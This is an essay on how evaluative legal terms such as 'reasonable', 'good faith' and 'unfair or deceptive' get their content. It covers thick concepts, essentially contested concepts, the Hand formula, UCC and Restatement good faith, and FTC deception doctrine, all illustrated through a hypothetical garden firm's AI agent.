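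Philosophers divide evaluative terms into thin and thick ones. Thin terms, such as "good", "right" and "permissible", express approval or disapproval but give little description. "Reasonable" is close to being a thin term. A reasonable price, a reasonable time and reasonable care have hardly anything in common except that each is good enough, and the noun supplies most of the description. Thick terms, such as "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish", combine an evaluation with what *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) calls a substantial amount of non-evaluative description. The US Constitution, for example, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Someone who calls a punishment cruel condemns it and also says something about the suffering it causes. A one-dollar fine for a serious fraud would be a bad punishment, but it could not be a cruel one because it would cause so little suffering.

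"Deceptive" has an even larger descriptive part. Conduct is deceptive only if it is likely to give someone a false belief, so the garden firm's cancellation page could be greedy, tiresome and badly designed without being deceptive. Evidence of usage therefore helps more with thick terms than with thin ones, because it can show what kind of facts the word requires and so rule out some applications. It helps less when those facts are present but the parties disagree about whether they are bad enough.

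Philosophers disagree about how far the descriptive part of a thick concept can be separated from the evaluative part. If the two can be separated completely, a reader could learn to apply "cruel" as a label for certain facts and leave the condemnation to others. Bernard Williams, who made thick concepts a central topic in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), doubted this. He held that an observer who ignores a community's values cannot learn one of its thick concepts just by sorting neutral features of the world, because the cases may have nothing in common except the point of evaluating them together. He also thought that an insightful observer could follow and anticipate the community's use of the concept without sharing its values. An agent could thus learn to apply "cruel" much as people do without having its own view of cruelty, but it would have to consider why people condemn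 what they condemn.

In *Legal as a Thick Concept*, Enoch and Toh propose that "legally valid" is a thick concept, one with both descriptive and normative content. This would explain why a legal judgment seems partly to report a fact, such as that a legislature passed something, and partly to say what people ought to do. But their proposal concerns the judgment that something is law, so the word "landscaping" in an insurance policy isn't evaluative even if the judgment that the policy is legally valid partly is.

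### One concept, several conceptions

People can disagree widely about what is fair or reasonable and still mean the same thing by the word. Ronald Dworkin explained this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) by distinguishing a concept from the rival conceptions of it that people hold. He imagined telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He would have some examples in mind, but would not accept that his instruction covered only those. A child might later persuade him that something he had never considered was unfair, or that one of his own examples was not, and the child would still be following the instruction. Dworkin would have given his children the concept of fairness and left them to work out the best conception of it.

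Under the law of sales, the turf supplier and the firm likewise share the concept of a reasonable time, but each has its own conception of it. The supplier gives weight to the weather and its queue of earlier orders, while the firm gives weight to a customer looking at bare soil. A reader who believes that lawmakers enacted their own conception would instead ask what those lawmakers considered reasonable. That is a factual question about the past, so the evidence would come from historical records, not current English usage.

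Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, made a stronger claim about a smaller group of concepts. He observed that people who disagree about whether a picture "is painted in oils" normally agree about how to use the words and differ over the paint, whereas people who disagree about whether it is "a work of art" often differ over the proper use of the term. He argued that some disputes of the second kind are genuine, though no argument can resolve them, because respectable arguments and evidence sustain each side.

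To show how this could happen, Gallie invented a championship in a game like skittles, with no points, no official judges and no closing date. Each team bowls in its own style, with one relying on speed and others on direction, height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best, and try to win others over. Gallie used the example to draw out several conditions for an essentially contested concept. People use such a concept to praise an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and changing circumstances can alter what counts as achieving it. Each party also knows that others contest its use of the word and has some appreciation of their criteria.

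The praise matters because the facts alone would not keep the dispute going. If several descriptions of the same facts are equally accurate, insisting on one is usually absurd. But if the descriptions rank the parts of an achievement, each side has a reason to defend its ranking, because the ranking determines what people should admire and imitate.

A sceptic could reply that the supporters are confused and the teams just have different aims, one to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. Gallie answered that the teams still compete for the same title if they all developed their styles by imitating a single admired team or tradition of play, which he called the exemplar. The exemplar's play had many good features, so honest admirers could weight them differently.

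"A reasonable time" meets most of these conditions. People use it to express approval of a performance that has several parts (speed, the state of the goods, warning of delay). Buyers and sellers rank these parts differently, and a drought or a strike can change what counts as good performance. An exemplar is harder to find, because the phrase does not derive from any admired delivery of turf. "Reasonable" is therefore probably not essentially contested in Gallie's full sense, and many disputes about it end when one side learns more about the trade. The argument about linguistic intuition depends only on the weaker claim that people can share the concept and disagree about a case.

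### The argument from disagreement

The argument runs as follows:

1. Speakers who share the meaning of "reasonable" can disagree about what is reasonable without any of them misusing the word.
2. Linguistic intuition is evidence only of usage that competent speakers share.
3. Linguistic intuition therefore cannot settle the cases about which competent speakers disagree in this way.

A story in R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) supports the first premise. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that correctly gives their word for "good", their most general word of praise. He applies it to people who are meek and gentle. The islanders apply it to people who are bold and collect many scalps. If the word described a type of person, as "red" describes a colour, the islanders would conclude that the missionary had learned it wrongly. Instead they understand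 him and are surprised at whom he praises. They agree with him about what the word means but disagree about how to live.

The story is about "good", the thinnest evaluative word, but "reasonable" works in a similar way. When the supplier calls nineteen days reasonable and the firm denies it, neither thinks the other misunderstands the word. By contrast, if two people who know every detail of the trampoline job still disagree about whether it is "landscaping", they most likely draw the boundary of the word in slightly different places. A survey could show which of them is closer to general usage, and that might well be enough to settle the question for them.

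Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh defend a related view in *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, without relying on Hare's idea that the shared part of the meaning is praise. They ask how lawyers can talk about the same topic, such as defamation or culpability, when they understand it very differently. They answer that the lawyers' thoughts and utterances are related in certain ways, and that what would best serve the core purposes of the practice determines what they are talking about. This supports the first premise, but it also makes legal questions harder to divide neatly, because if the purposes of a practice help to fix what a legal term refers to, asking what the term means may already involve values.

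The second premise depends on what we can learn from a speaker's intuition about a word. Where all competent speakers agree, one speaker's sense that a word fits is a good sign of how everyone uses it. Where speakers who all know the word disagree, one speaker's sense that nineteen days "isn't reasonable" expresses an evaluation of the delivery. Polling more speakers would show how many share that evaluation. This lay judgment may be worth having, but it is not evidence about what "reasonable" means.

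The argument leaves open whether evaluative questions have correct answers. Hart thought that an authority setting a "fair rate" for an industry has to find a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests and cannot treat the question as having only one correct answer. Dworkin believed that even hard legal cases almost always have a right answer, which judges reach through moral and political argument. Both views fit the argument, because neither Hart nor Dworkin expected a dictionary or a sense of usage to supply the answer.

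### Objections to the argument

"Reasonable" seems to mean more than "usual". If it meant only that, the firm and the supplier would be arguing about how long turf normally takes, and values would have nothing to do with it. G. E. Moore's open question, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), provides a test. Moore noticed that for any proposed definition of "good", such as "pleasant", one can accept that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Similarly, a buyer can say, "I know every grower takes three weeks, but is that reasonable?" That question makes sense, whereas it would be silly to ask whether the usual time was usual.

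A known weakness of Moore's test is that it cannot show that two expressions never refer to the same thing. Before chemists analysed water, people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. The test does show that speakers do not treat the two expressions as synonyms, and the argument depends only on this, since it is about what speakers know by knowing the word. Common practice can still be good evidence of what is reasonable, and surveys covered later find that it influences people's judgments. Even if "reasonable" did mean "usual", linguistic intuition would not settle the case, because a person can understand the word "usual" without knowing how long turf takes to arrive.

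Another objection is that records of usage contain evaluations as well as examples of how to use "reasonable". A large collection of text includes angry reviews of late deliveries, growers' replies, advice columns and judgments, in which people evaluate particular delays. A language model trained on this material may have learned a good deal about what people consider reasonable, as well as what they mean by the word.

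This is correct, and it limits what the argument shows. The second premise covers only linguistic intuition, not everything a model can learn from text. A model's answer about the turf may be useful evidence of how people have judged similar delays, but the agent should not treat it as a report of what the words mean, because the two kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. Reviews over-represent dissatisfied customers, which matters little for studying how people use "late" but a great deal for deciding how late is too late. Past evaluations can also be wrong or out of date in a way that past usage cannot. If most people once used "landscaping" for a certain job, the word then covered that job, but most people could have been mistaken in considering a dangerous machine reasonably safe.

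Clear cases are the most awkward for the argument. If the turf had taken three years, anyone who called that "a reasonable time" would seem not to understand the phrase. Hart made the same point about fair rates. A rate is not fair if it is so high that the business holds the public to ransom for a vital service, or so low that nobody would run the business. He thought lawmakers could identify such extremes from the start. Knowing English may therefore be enough to decide some cases under an evaluative standard.

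One reply is that the agreement comes from shared values and not from the word. If the supplier explained that a plant disease had led the government to ban all sales of turf for three years, listeners would treat this as a defence of the delay, not as a sign that he was using "reasonable" in a private sense. But if he said that three years was reasonable because he likes the number three, they would wonder whether he knew the word. Competence with the word seems to include some knowledge of what kind of thing counts as a reason. It is hard to say where that knowledge ends and shared values begin, but the conclusion is safe either way because it covers only disputed cases. Hart added that the extremes seldom occur in practice and that the real difficulties lie between them.

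### Why lawmakers choose such words

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, offers an economic explanation for why legislatures use evaluative words even though they cause so much argument. He distinguishes rules from standards by timing, since a standard gets its content only after people have acted, usually from a court. Rules typically cost more to create because someone has to work out the details in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging what they did.

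As an invented example, suppose that a rule costs $200,000 more to write than a standard but saves $400 each time somebody has to apply it. The rule pays for itself after 500 applications. A speed limit is applied far more often than that. Replacing "a reasonable time" for delivery with a separate deadline for every kind of goods, including pianos, gravel and wedding cakes, would not pay for itself, because some of those deadlines would hardly ever be applied. The calculation leaves out the quality of the results. A fixed deadline of fourteen days would condemn some sellers who had done their best and excuse others who could have delivered the next morning.

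Kaplow also notes that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires of them, which puts standards at a disadvantage. An AI agent that can easily estimate what "reasonable" demands does not necessarily remove this disadvantage, because the estimate may be wrong and a court may not decide what the standard required until after the agent has acted.

However, a law can leave its content to be settled later without requiring a value judgment. A law against "toxic" weedkillers that doesn't list the chemicals does this, but toxicologists can supply most of the missing content. When lawmakers choose "reasonable" or "fair", they also postpone deciding which interests should give way. Hart explains why they do so in some areas and not in others. A legislature can simply forbid killing, because very few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting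 life and it can list those few, such as self-defence, as exceptions. But when the law requires people to take care, so many different interests can compete with safety that lawmakers cannot say in advance how much of each people should sacrifice. For example, stopping, looking and listening before crossing a road is nearly always sensible and takes little effort, but it may not be sensible for a driver whose passenger is bleeding to death.

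According to Hart, they can handle this in two ways. They may set a general aim, such as a fair rate or a safe system of work, and have an administrative body turn it into detailed rules for each industry before anyone faces a penalty. Or, where the situations are part of common experience, they may rely on ordinary judgments of what is reasonable. Individuals then have to strike the balance themselves, and a court may correct them later. The garden firm's agent is in this second position with the turf.

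Is someone who applies an evaluative standard finding out what the law already says? Raz (2004), in *Incorporation by Law*, doubts that the law can incorporate moral principles. On his account, a law that demands fairness directs people to moral considerations but does not turn those considerations into law. Similarly, a New York court may have to apply French law to a contract signed in Lyon, but this does not make French law part of the law of New York. A statute can therefore require people to act fairly without containing an account of fairness.

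Other legal philosophers think that morality does become part of the law when a statute refers to it. On their view, an agent that refuses a contract term as unfair is making a moral judgment as part of finding out what the law is. If Raz is right, the agent is instead exercising moral judgment because the law requires it to, and its designers cannot claim that it only reads and obeys. Either way, the agent cannot get the answer from the meaning of "fair". Once a court has ruled that a particular term is unfair, though, the ruling is law that the agent can look up.

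## Reasonable care and good faith: how doctrine gives them content

Courts have ruled many times on what "reasonable care" and "good faith" require, and a lawyer who needs to apply either phrase will start with those rulings. They can surprise someone who knows only the ordinary meaning of the words. For example, a firm may be negligent even if it is as careful as its competitors, and a landlord may act in bad faith without breaking any promise in the lease.

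### Custom and the tugs without radios

In the law of accidents, people are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, and they usually have to pay for the harm that results. A natural defence is that nobody else in the trade takes more care. The leading American case on this defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

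In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey the next day and lost two barges. A radio forecast the evening before had predicted fresh to strong winds. The crews missed it because the only radios on board were private sets that did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one towing company on the coast did.

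Hand held the tugs responsible anyway. He agreed that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but added that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices and that courts must have the last word on what care requires. He reasoned that a suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if someone maintained it, and gave the barges a great deal of protection.

Whitney's longer extract from *The T.J. Hooper*, prepared for economics students, shows that Hand did not need to go so far. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was "no custom at all" for the owner to rely on. Later courts have still adopted the broader statement. In 2000 a federal court in New York quoted it in a dispute over a shipment, where an expert witness had conceded that a trucker could not ignore temperature instructions just because the shipping document omitted them.

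Custom is still evidence of reasonable care. If every firm in a trade leaves out a precaution, the precaution may be more expensive or less useful than an outsider supposes, and a claimant will have to explain why the whole trade is wrong. But even an accurate survey of what firms do cannot settle whether they took reasonable care.

### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later Hand set out more fully what a court should weigh. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) concerned the *Anna C*, a barge moored in New York harbour in January 1944. Two men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines badly. She drifted off with five other barges and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barge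 broke loose. The barge's owner would have to bear part of the loss from the sinking if it had been careless in leaving her unattended.

Hand began with a century of precedents. In 1843 a judge had held a schooner liable for breaking loose with nobody on board, even though leaving ships empty was the custom in that harbour. Hand's own court had once faulted a bargee for going ashore to have breakfast, because he must have known that dockworkers might cast off his lines. In another case it had excused a bargee who was away overnight when no danger seemed likely. Hand concluded that there was no general rule about absent bargees, because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary from case to case: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

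B < P × L.

Suppose the garden firm leaves pits open while it installs ponds and sunken trampolines. Temporary fencing would cost $3,000 a year. Without it, there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody will fall in, causing a loss of $200,000, so the expected annual loss is 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000. The fence would cost less than that, so leaving it out is negligent, and after *The T.J. Hooper* it is no defense that no garden firm in the country puts one up. If the chance of an accident were only 1 percent, the expected loss would be $2,000, less than the cost of the fence, and the firm would not be negligent under the formula.

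The example assumes that a fence would prevent every accident. If it would prevent only half of them, the firm would be spending $3,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2,000, and it would not be negligent to go without the fence. The right-hand side should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent.

Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or when a harbour is so crowded that tugs keep moving the barges. He counted a bargee's freedom to go ashore as part of the burden, although it has no market price, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He ruled narrowly that, in a busy wartime harbour, it was fair to expect a bargee to be on board during the working hours of daylight unless he had an excuse. This bargee had made up a story to explain his absence, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.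 Hand left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, and allowed that if the custom was to go ashore then, custom should control.

An agent can easily do the multiplication, but choosing the inputs is hard. Someone has to put a price on a child's broken back, decide whether the ugliness of a fence counts as a burden, and estimate a probability for which the firm may have no records. The formula does at least identify the facts that matter, so the agent would know to check how deep the pits are and whether children live next door.

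### Rival theories of the reasonable person

Judges and lawyers often describe reasonable care as the care a "reasonable person" would take, but scholars disagree about who this person is. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, divides their theories into descriptive, prescriptive and mixed ones.

The main descriptive theory is that a reasonable person behaves as people do on average. Its advantages are that researchers could measure average behavior and that people can usually find out what others do. But it is hard to reconcile with *The T.J. Hooper*, because under it a careless trade would set its own standard.

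The Hand formula is the best-known expression of a cost-benefit theory, under which reasonable people take every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. A third theory treats the reasonable person as what a leading textbook calls "a personification of a community ideal". Evidence for an ideal differs from evidence for average conduct. For example, most drivers in a town may look at their phones at red lights and still agree, when asked, that a careful driver would not.

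Critics of the cost-benefit theory object that it adds up gains and losses as though they all fell on one person. If the garden firm leaves out the fence, the firm saves money while the neighbour's child bears the danger. On a theory of mutual respect, care is reasonable if it reflects terms that people could fairly ask of one another, given that each wants to be safe and free to act. Gregory Keating defends a view of this kind in *Reasonableness and Rationality in Negligence Theory* (1996).

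The theories agree about most accidents, but small changes to the example make them disagree. If a fence costs $3,000, the expected loss is $4,000 and no other firm uses fences, only the average-conduct theory clearly excuses the firm. If the fence costs $5,000, the cost-benefit theory excuses the firm too. A believer in mutual respect could still object that $5,000 a year is not much for a business to spend on keeping children out of a pit. Under the community-ideal theory, the answer depends on what local people think a decent contractor would do, which nobody can calculate from the figures.

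*The T.J. Hooper* rules out average conduct as the whole test, but no case has established which of the other theories is correct, and judges seldom need to choose. Some scholars prefer a mixture, including Kevin Tobia, who argues that reasonableness is partly statistical and partly prescriptive. Ordinary people may lean towards the statistical side, since Arbel reports that they give more weight to what others do than to costs and benefits (discussed in a later section).

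### The work of judge and jury

In an ordinary American negligence trial, the judge explains the law and the jury decides both what happened and whether the defendant took reasonable care. The judge decides the second question only if reasonable jurors could not disagree about the answer. Standard instructions usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the circumstances, without mentioning the Hand formula. Hand's two cases were unusual because they fell under admiralty law, the law of shipping, where a judge normally sits without a jury.

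A jury does not have to explain its verdict, and the verdict does not bind later juries. Two juries can hear nearly identical evidence about an open pit and reach opposite results without either making a legal error. Most doctrine therefore comes from judges, who sometimes try to turn a recurring question about care into a fixed rule. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a driver who cannot otherwise tell whether a train is coming must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out may be useless or dangerous, since a train can arrive while the driver walks back to the car. The Court limited Holmes's rule and returned the question to the jury.

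The jury is supposed to bring the community's standards into the courtroom. Arbel notes that it does this imperfectly, because of how courts select jurors and how opposing lawyers present the evidence, and that most disputes never reach a jury. So even an agent that knew the precedents perfectly could often estimate only a probability. It might conclude that seven juries in ten would find the firm careless, and it would still have to decide whether to put up the fence.

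It is also unclear whose abilities the reasonable person should have when a machine acts. O'Keefe and colleagues think that an AI agent's negligence may, in some contexts, be harder to establish than a particular intention. For offences that depend on a state of mind, they suggest asking what a reasonable person with the agent's information and cognitive capabilities would have expected to happen. If courts applied that test to negligence, they might demand more of an agent than of a tired foreman, because the agent can check the weather, the site plan and the accident records before each job.

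### Good faith in American contract law

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states have enacted with some variations, governs purchases of turf and paving in the United States. It requires both sides to perform and enforce every contract it covers in good faith. Until 2001 its general definition of good faith was "honesty in fact", although merchants who dealt in goods already had to meet a higher standard. The present definition, which Colorado (2021) has in its own code, is "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing".

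The change made a new kind of evidence relevant. CALI's *Good Faith*, a lesson for law students, discusses a borrower named Reid whose bank refused him credit. If good faith meant only honesty, Reid would have to prove what the bank's staff were thinking, which is difficult without documents. Under the wider definition, he could call another banker to testify that a reasonable banker would have given him the credit. That banker would testify as an expert on banking, since the court would want to know how fair-minded lenders behave.

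Good faith and reasonable care both refer to reasonable standards, but they are separate requirements. ALI and NCCUSL, the two bodies responsible for the UCC, explain in their *Official Comments to Article 1* that fair dealing concerns how fairly someone acts, not how carefully. If the garden agent orders the wrong turf because it misread a form, it has been careless but has not acted in bad faith.

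The garden firm mostly promises its own customers work, which the UCC's rules on selling goods do not usually govern. Judge-made law covers these promises, and its best-known summary is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which the American Law Institute published in 1981. Section 205 imposes "a duty of good faith and fair dealing" on each party to every contract. The official comment links good faith to the parties' common purpose and the other side's justified expectations, and excludes from it conduct that violates community standards of decency, fairness or reasonableness.

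Both texts still require judgment because they explain one evaluative phrase with others. A reader who looks up "good faith" learns that it involves "fair dealing" but still has to work out what is fair. MacMahon (2015) quotes a description of good faith as "an intangible and abstract quality with no technical meaning". This is true in that no formula defines good faith, but it could mislead an agent into thinking the everyday meaning is enough.

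### Summers and Burton on what good faith means

*Good Faith Revisited* (Summers, 2009) defends a theory that Summers first published in 1968 and that shaped the Restatement's comment. He calls "good faith" an "excluder" because, in his view, it has no general meaning of its own and serves to rule out many different forms of bad faith. The philosopher J. L. Austin, whom he cites, had said something similar about "real". A duck may be real as opposed to a decoy, a toy or a picture, and these have little in common except that they are not ducks.

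In an example from the Restatement, A does work for B, who has agreed to pay whatever he alone judges reasonable. When the work is finished, B refuses to decide on any figure. This is bad faith, and a court will fix the payment. Once we identify the bad faith, we can state the duty it violates, which is to exercise reasonable judgment about the value of the work.

Steven Burton objected that this theory begs the question and gives too little guidance. Summers replied that courts state their reasons whenever they rule out a kind of conduct, and that those reasons guide later cases. He also saw relatively little conflict among the decisions and thought outcomes were often quite predictable.

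Burton's alternative relies on the economics of the bargain. As Feinman explains in *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations* (2014), people who make a contract give up certain opportunities, and they act in bad faith if they try to get them back. Suppose the garden firm promises to buy all the paving it needs from one supplier. It has given up the chance to buy from a cheaper one. If it then sets up a second company to buy paving from a rival, and reports that it no longer needs any itself, it is trying to get that chance back. Burton argued that such a doctrine saves money, because the parties can rely on the law instead of writing terms to block every trick.

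Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, judges on the federal appeals court in Chicago, took a similar position. Posner described good faith as "a stab at approximating the terms the parties would have negotiated" if they had foreseen the problem. He did not think it brought moral principles into contract law. The two approaches differ when conduct seems indecent but does not take back anything either side gave up, because only Summers and the Restatement direct the court to standards of decency outside the contract.

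American courts cite both, and Feinman finds many of their opinions confused. That does not necessarily contradict what Summers says about predictability, because judges may largely agree that certain familiar tricks are wrong but explain poorly why. Neither author counted outcomes, though, and an agent would be unwise to assume that the law is equally settled everywhere. Applying Florida law, for instance, a federal appeals court rejected a Burger King franchisee's claim that the company had acted in bad faith by authorising a competing restaurant nearby. It held that he could not sue for bad faith without pointing to an express term that Burger King had broken.

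### Good intentions and bad faith

In everyday speech, to act in good faith is to be sincere or to mean well. The legal standard requires more than honesty. Newman (1997) quotes the Restatement's comment that a person can violate good faith "even though the actor believes his conduct to be justified", and that failing to act can also violate it. Eisenberg (2018), in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law*, requires that a person's belief that an action is proper be at least rational and have some basis in morality. He adds the commercial standards of fair dealing as a further test.

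A party can act in bad faith without breaking any express term of a contract. In *Brunswick Hills Racquet Club v. Route 18 Shopping Center Associates* (2005), a tenant held an option that required notice and a payment. It gave notice but did not pay in time, largely because the landlord and its lawyer responded to the tenant's letters and calls with what the court described as "a series of written and verbal evasions". The landlord stood to gain if the option lapsed. It had broken no express term of the lease, and a businessman might well think that reminding tenants to pay was not its job, but the New Jersey Supreme Court held that it had acted in bad faith.

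Feinman criticises the opinion because the court also called proof of a bad motive "vital". That is hard to reconcile with the rule, which the court repeated, that evasions violate good faith even if the person thinks them justified. As he reads the UCC and the Restatement, someone can fall short of good faith by failing to meet the objective standard, whatever the motive. An agent that advises a New Jersey landlord therefore has to deal with a precedent that supports the everyday idea that bad faith involves a bad motive, and with a UCC and Restatement that do not require one.

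Company law departs even further from everyday usage. Directors owe their company a duty of good faith, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2006 Delaware Supreme Court decision, in a lawsuit about the Walt Disney Company, for the principle that directors breach this duty if they intentionally cause the company to break the law. For example, the directors of a delivery company might tell its drivers to ignore parking laws because the fines cost less than the delays. Even if they sincerely want to make money for the shareholders and have done the sums correctly, they are legally acting in bad faith, although most people would call them loyal. An AI henchman would show the same kind of loyalty, and O'Keefe and colleagues use the comparison to argue that the law already builds obedience to law into the artificial actors it creates, such as companies.

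Comparing English and American law makes the role of doctrine especially clear, because judges in both countries share a language. English courts do not recognise a general duty of good faith in contracts. In *Walford v Miles* (1992) the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to negotiate in good faith. Some judges since *Yam Seng v International Trade Corporation* (2013) have implied a duty of good faith into certain long-term contracts, but most commercial contracts contain one only if the parties put it there. A Londoner and a New Yorker can therefore understand the phrase in the same way and still owe their suppliers different duties. An agent may meet yet another version in sales between countries that have joined the United Nations sales convention. Zeller and Walters (2021) list readings of good faith that range from honesty in fact to a "spirit of solidarity".

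### The turf and the misplaced decimal point

The garden agent's turf arrived nineteen days after the order. Under the UCC, whether a time is reasonable depends on the nature, purpose and circumstances of the required action. The agent should therefore consider the turf's shelf life, the habits of the trade, and how quickly the same supplier filled earlier orders.

Custom matters more here than it did for the tugs, because the UCC treats the usages of a trade, and the parties' own past dealings, as part of what they agreed. A buyer and a seller who choose to do business in a trade can fairly expect each other to follow its customs, whereas a child who falls into a pit hasn't agreed to any. If growers generally take three weeks in April and the supplier knew of no special hurry, nineteen days was probably reasonable. But if the last ten orders from this supplier all arrived within five days,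 the firm has a good argument that this one was late.

Ordinary intuition is most likely to mislead the agent about what to do next. Under the UCC, a buyer who has accepted the goods must tell the seller about a breach within a reasonable time or lose any remedy for it, so waiting a few months to complain could leave the buyer without a remedy, even if it seems considerate. If the agent rejects the turf, it should tell the supplier why, because LexisNexis' *Commercial Transactions The Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* lists "rejecting performance for unstated reasons" among the kinds of behaviour that courts have held to violate the duty of good faith.

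The supplier's misprinted price list raises the question of good faith. The agent knows about the mistake, and its plan depends on ordering before anyone notices. It would not have to lie, and many people would see nothing wrong in buying at the printed price. But Summers's theory would probably class the plan as an evasion of the spirit of the bargain. On Burton's theory, the firm gave up the chance of almost free paving when it agreed to buy at the supplier's genuine prices. Posner's test supports the same conclusion, since two businesses drafting a long supply contract would surely have agreed to correct misprints.

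Posner decided a closely parallel case, *Market Street Associates v. Frey* (1991). A lease gave the tenant the right to buy the property cheaply if the landlord refused to discuss financing improvements. The tenant asked for financing without mentioning that clause, the landlord refused, and the tenant claimed the right to buy. Posner held that the tenant would have acted in bad faith if it knew the landlord had forgotten the clause and it meant to profit from the oversight. He sent the case back for a trial on what the tenant believed. The garden agent's records would leave little doubt about what it knew.

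The order might not even save the firm money, because under the separate doctrine of mistake, a court can usually release a seller from a bargain if the price was a serious clerical error and the buyer had reason to know it. The agent should ask the supplier to confirm the price before it orders. If the supplier replies that it cut the price deliberately to clear its yard, the firm may buy as much as the contract allows, even if the agent has worked out that paving prices are about to rise. Posner similarly wrote that a party may profit from knowing the market better than the other side, but not from the other side's oversight about its own rights under the contract.

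## Unfair or deceptive practices: one phrase, two kinds of question

The garden agent still has to decide about the firm's cancellation page, which takes departing members through five screens, each with a larger button for staying. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Because Congress joined the adjectives with "or", an unfair practice can break the law even if it deceives no one. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* describes a case in which the FTC alleged that the delivery platform Grubhub blocked diners who had loaded large gift-card balances, froze their money and did not tell them how to object. The FTC charged this as unfair, which does not depend on what the diners believed.

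Deception depends largely on how people understand what a seller tells them. Knowing how people ordinarily use words therefore helps much more in judging deception than in judging unfairness.

### What an advertisement conveys

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out a test with three elements. A representation, omission or practice must be (1) likely to mislead consumers who are (2) acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be (3) material, which means likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to find anyone the seller actually fooled. Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 statement, but the FTC (2016) later restated the same test.

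To decide whether an advertisement is deceptive, the FTC has to know what people take it to claim. The label on Listerine, a mouthwash, stated that it "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" and then recommended it for bad breath, colds and sore throats. The FTC found that placing these statements together conveyed that Listerine could prevent or cure colds because it killed germs. The label did not say this outright, and looking up "germs" and "colds" would not have revealed it, but readers inferred it from the order of the phrases. The FTC judges an advertisement as a whole and calls what readers take away from it the net impression.

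Search advertising raises the same issue. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Secures $2.1 Million Settlement with Bill Payment Firm Doxo*, the FTC alleged Doxo bought search advertisements whose headlines named the customer's utility or lender but not Doxo. Someone who searches for a water company and sees its name in the headline will probably expect the link to lead to that company. Doxo settled in August 2026.

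An agent's sense of how people read words should help it most when it judges net impression. Under the law of deception, the agent has to find out what ordinary people understand, whereas the law of good faith often overrides what ordinary people mean by "good faith." A language model that predicts well how customers will understand a headline is predicting a legally relevant fact, and it can do so before the firm publishes anything.

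The FTC often works out an implied claim by reading the advertisement. When that is not enough, it looks for outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys and copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they took it to mean. The FTC once dismissed a complaint that a seller of unmarked crafts in Alaska had led customers to think Alaska Natives made them by hand. The items themselves did not prove that customers would assume this, and the agency's lawyers had no evidence that they did.

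Arbel proposes simulated respondents, discussed in the next section, partly because surveys are expensive. He cites an estimate that each survey the federal government runs costs $65,000.

A model can also answer the wrong question about how people read something. Suppose the third of the garden firm's screens has a button labelled "Continue", and a survey of 1,000 members finds that 820 understand that pressing it continues their membership, while 180 think it continues the cancellation. For a question of ordinary meaning, 82 percent would be a comfortable majority. But the FTC treats a material practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", so the 180 members who misread the button could be enough to make it deceptive.

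The FTC's statement gives no percentage for a significant minority. In a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre advertising, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement had misled 15 percent, or even 10 percent, of the buying public. An agent that asks a model only for the most likely reading of "Continue" could therefore approve an unlawful button. It should also ask how else people would read the word, and how many would read it each way.

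### Reasonable consumers and material claims

Misled customers' reading also has to be reasonable, so counting them is not enough. In a 1963 decision, the FTC imagined a few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and concluded that an American baker could still use the name. A survey could establish how many people believe this, but someone must still judge how much misunderstanding a seller has to guard against.

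Earlier decisions make that judgment easier. An accurate statement in small print often fails to correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. In one case, however, the text below a possibly misleading headline did correct it, because people had to read the text to enter the advertised contest. The FTC also tolerates obvious exaggeration that customers don't take seriously. The seller of a television antenna defended the words "electronic miracle" on this ground. The FTC accepted that people often use "miracle" loosely, but found that the phrase made the seller's other inflated claims more believable.

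When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It expects doctors to read a drug advertisement with more knowledge than the general public, and it recognises that terminally ill people may be especially likely to believe exaggerated claims of a cure. Children may not realise that an advertiser can exaggerate. If the garden firm showed a cartoon in which a lawn grows overnight, most parents would take it as a joke, but a six-year-old might expect a real lawn to do the same.

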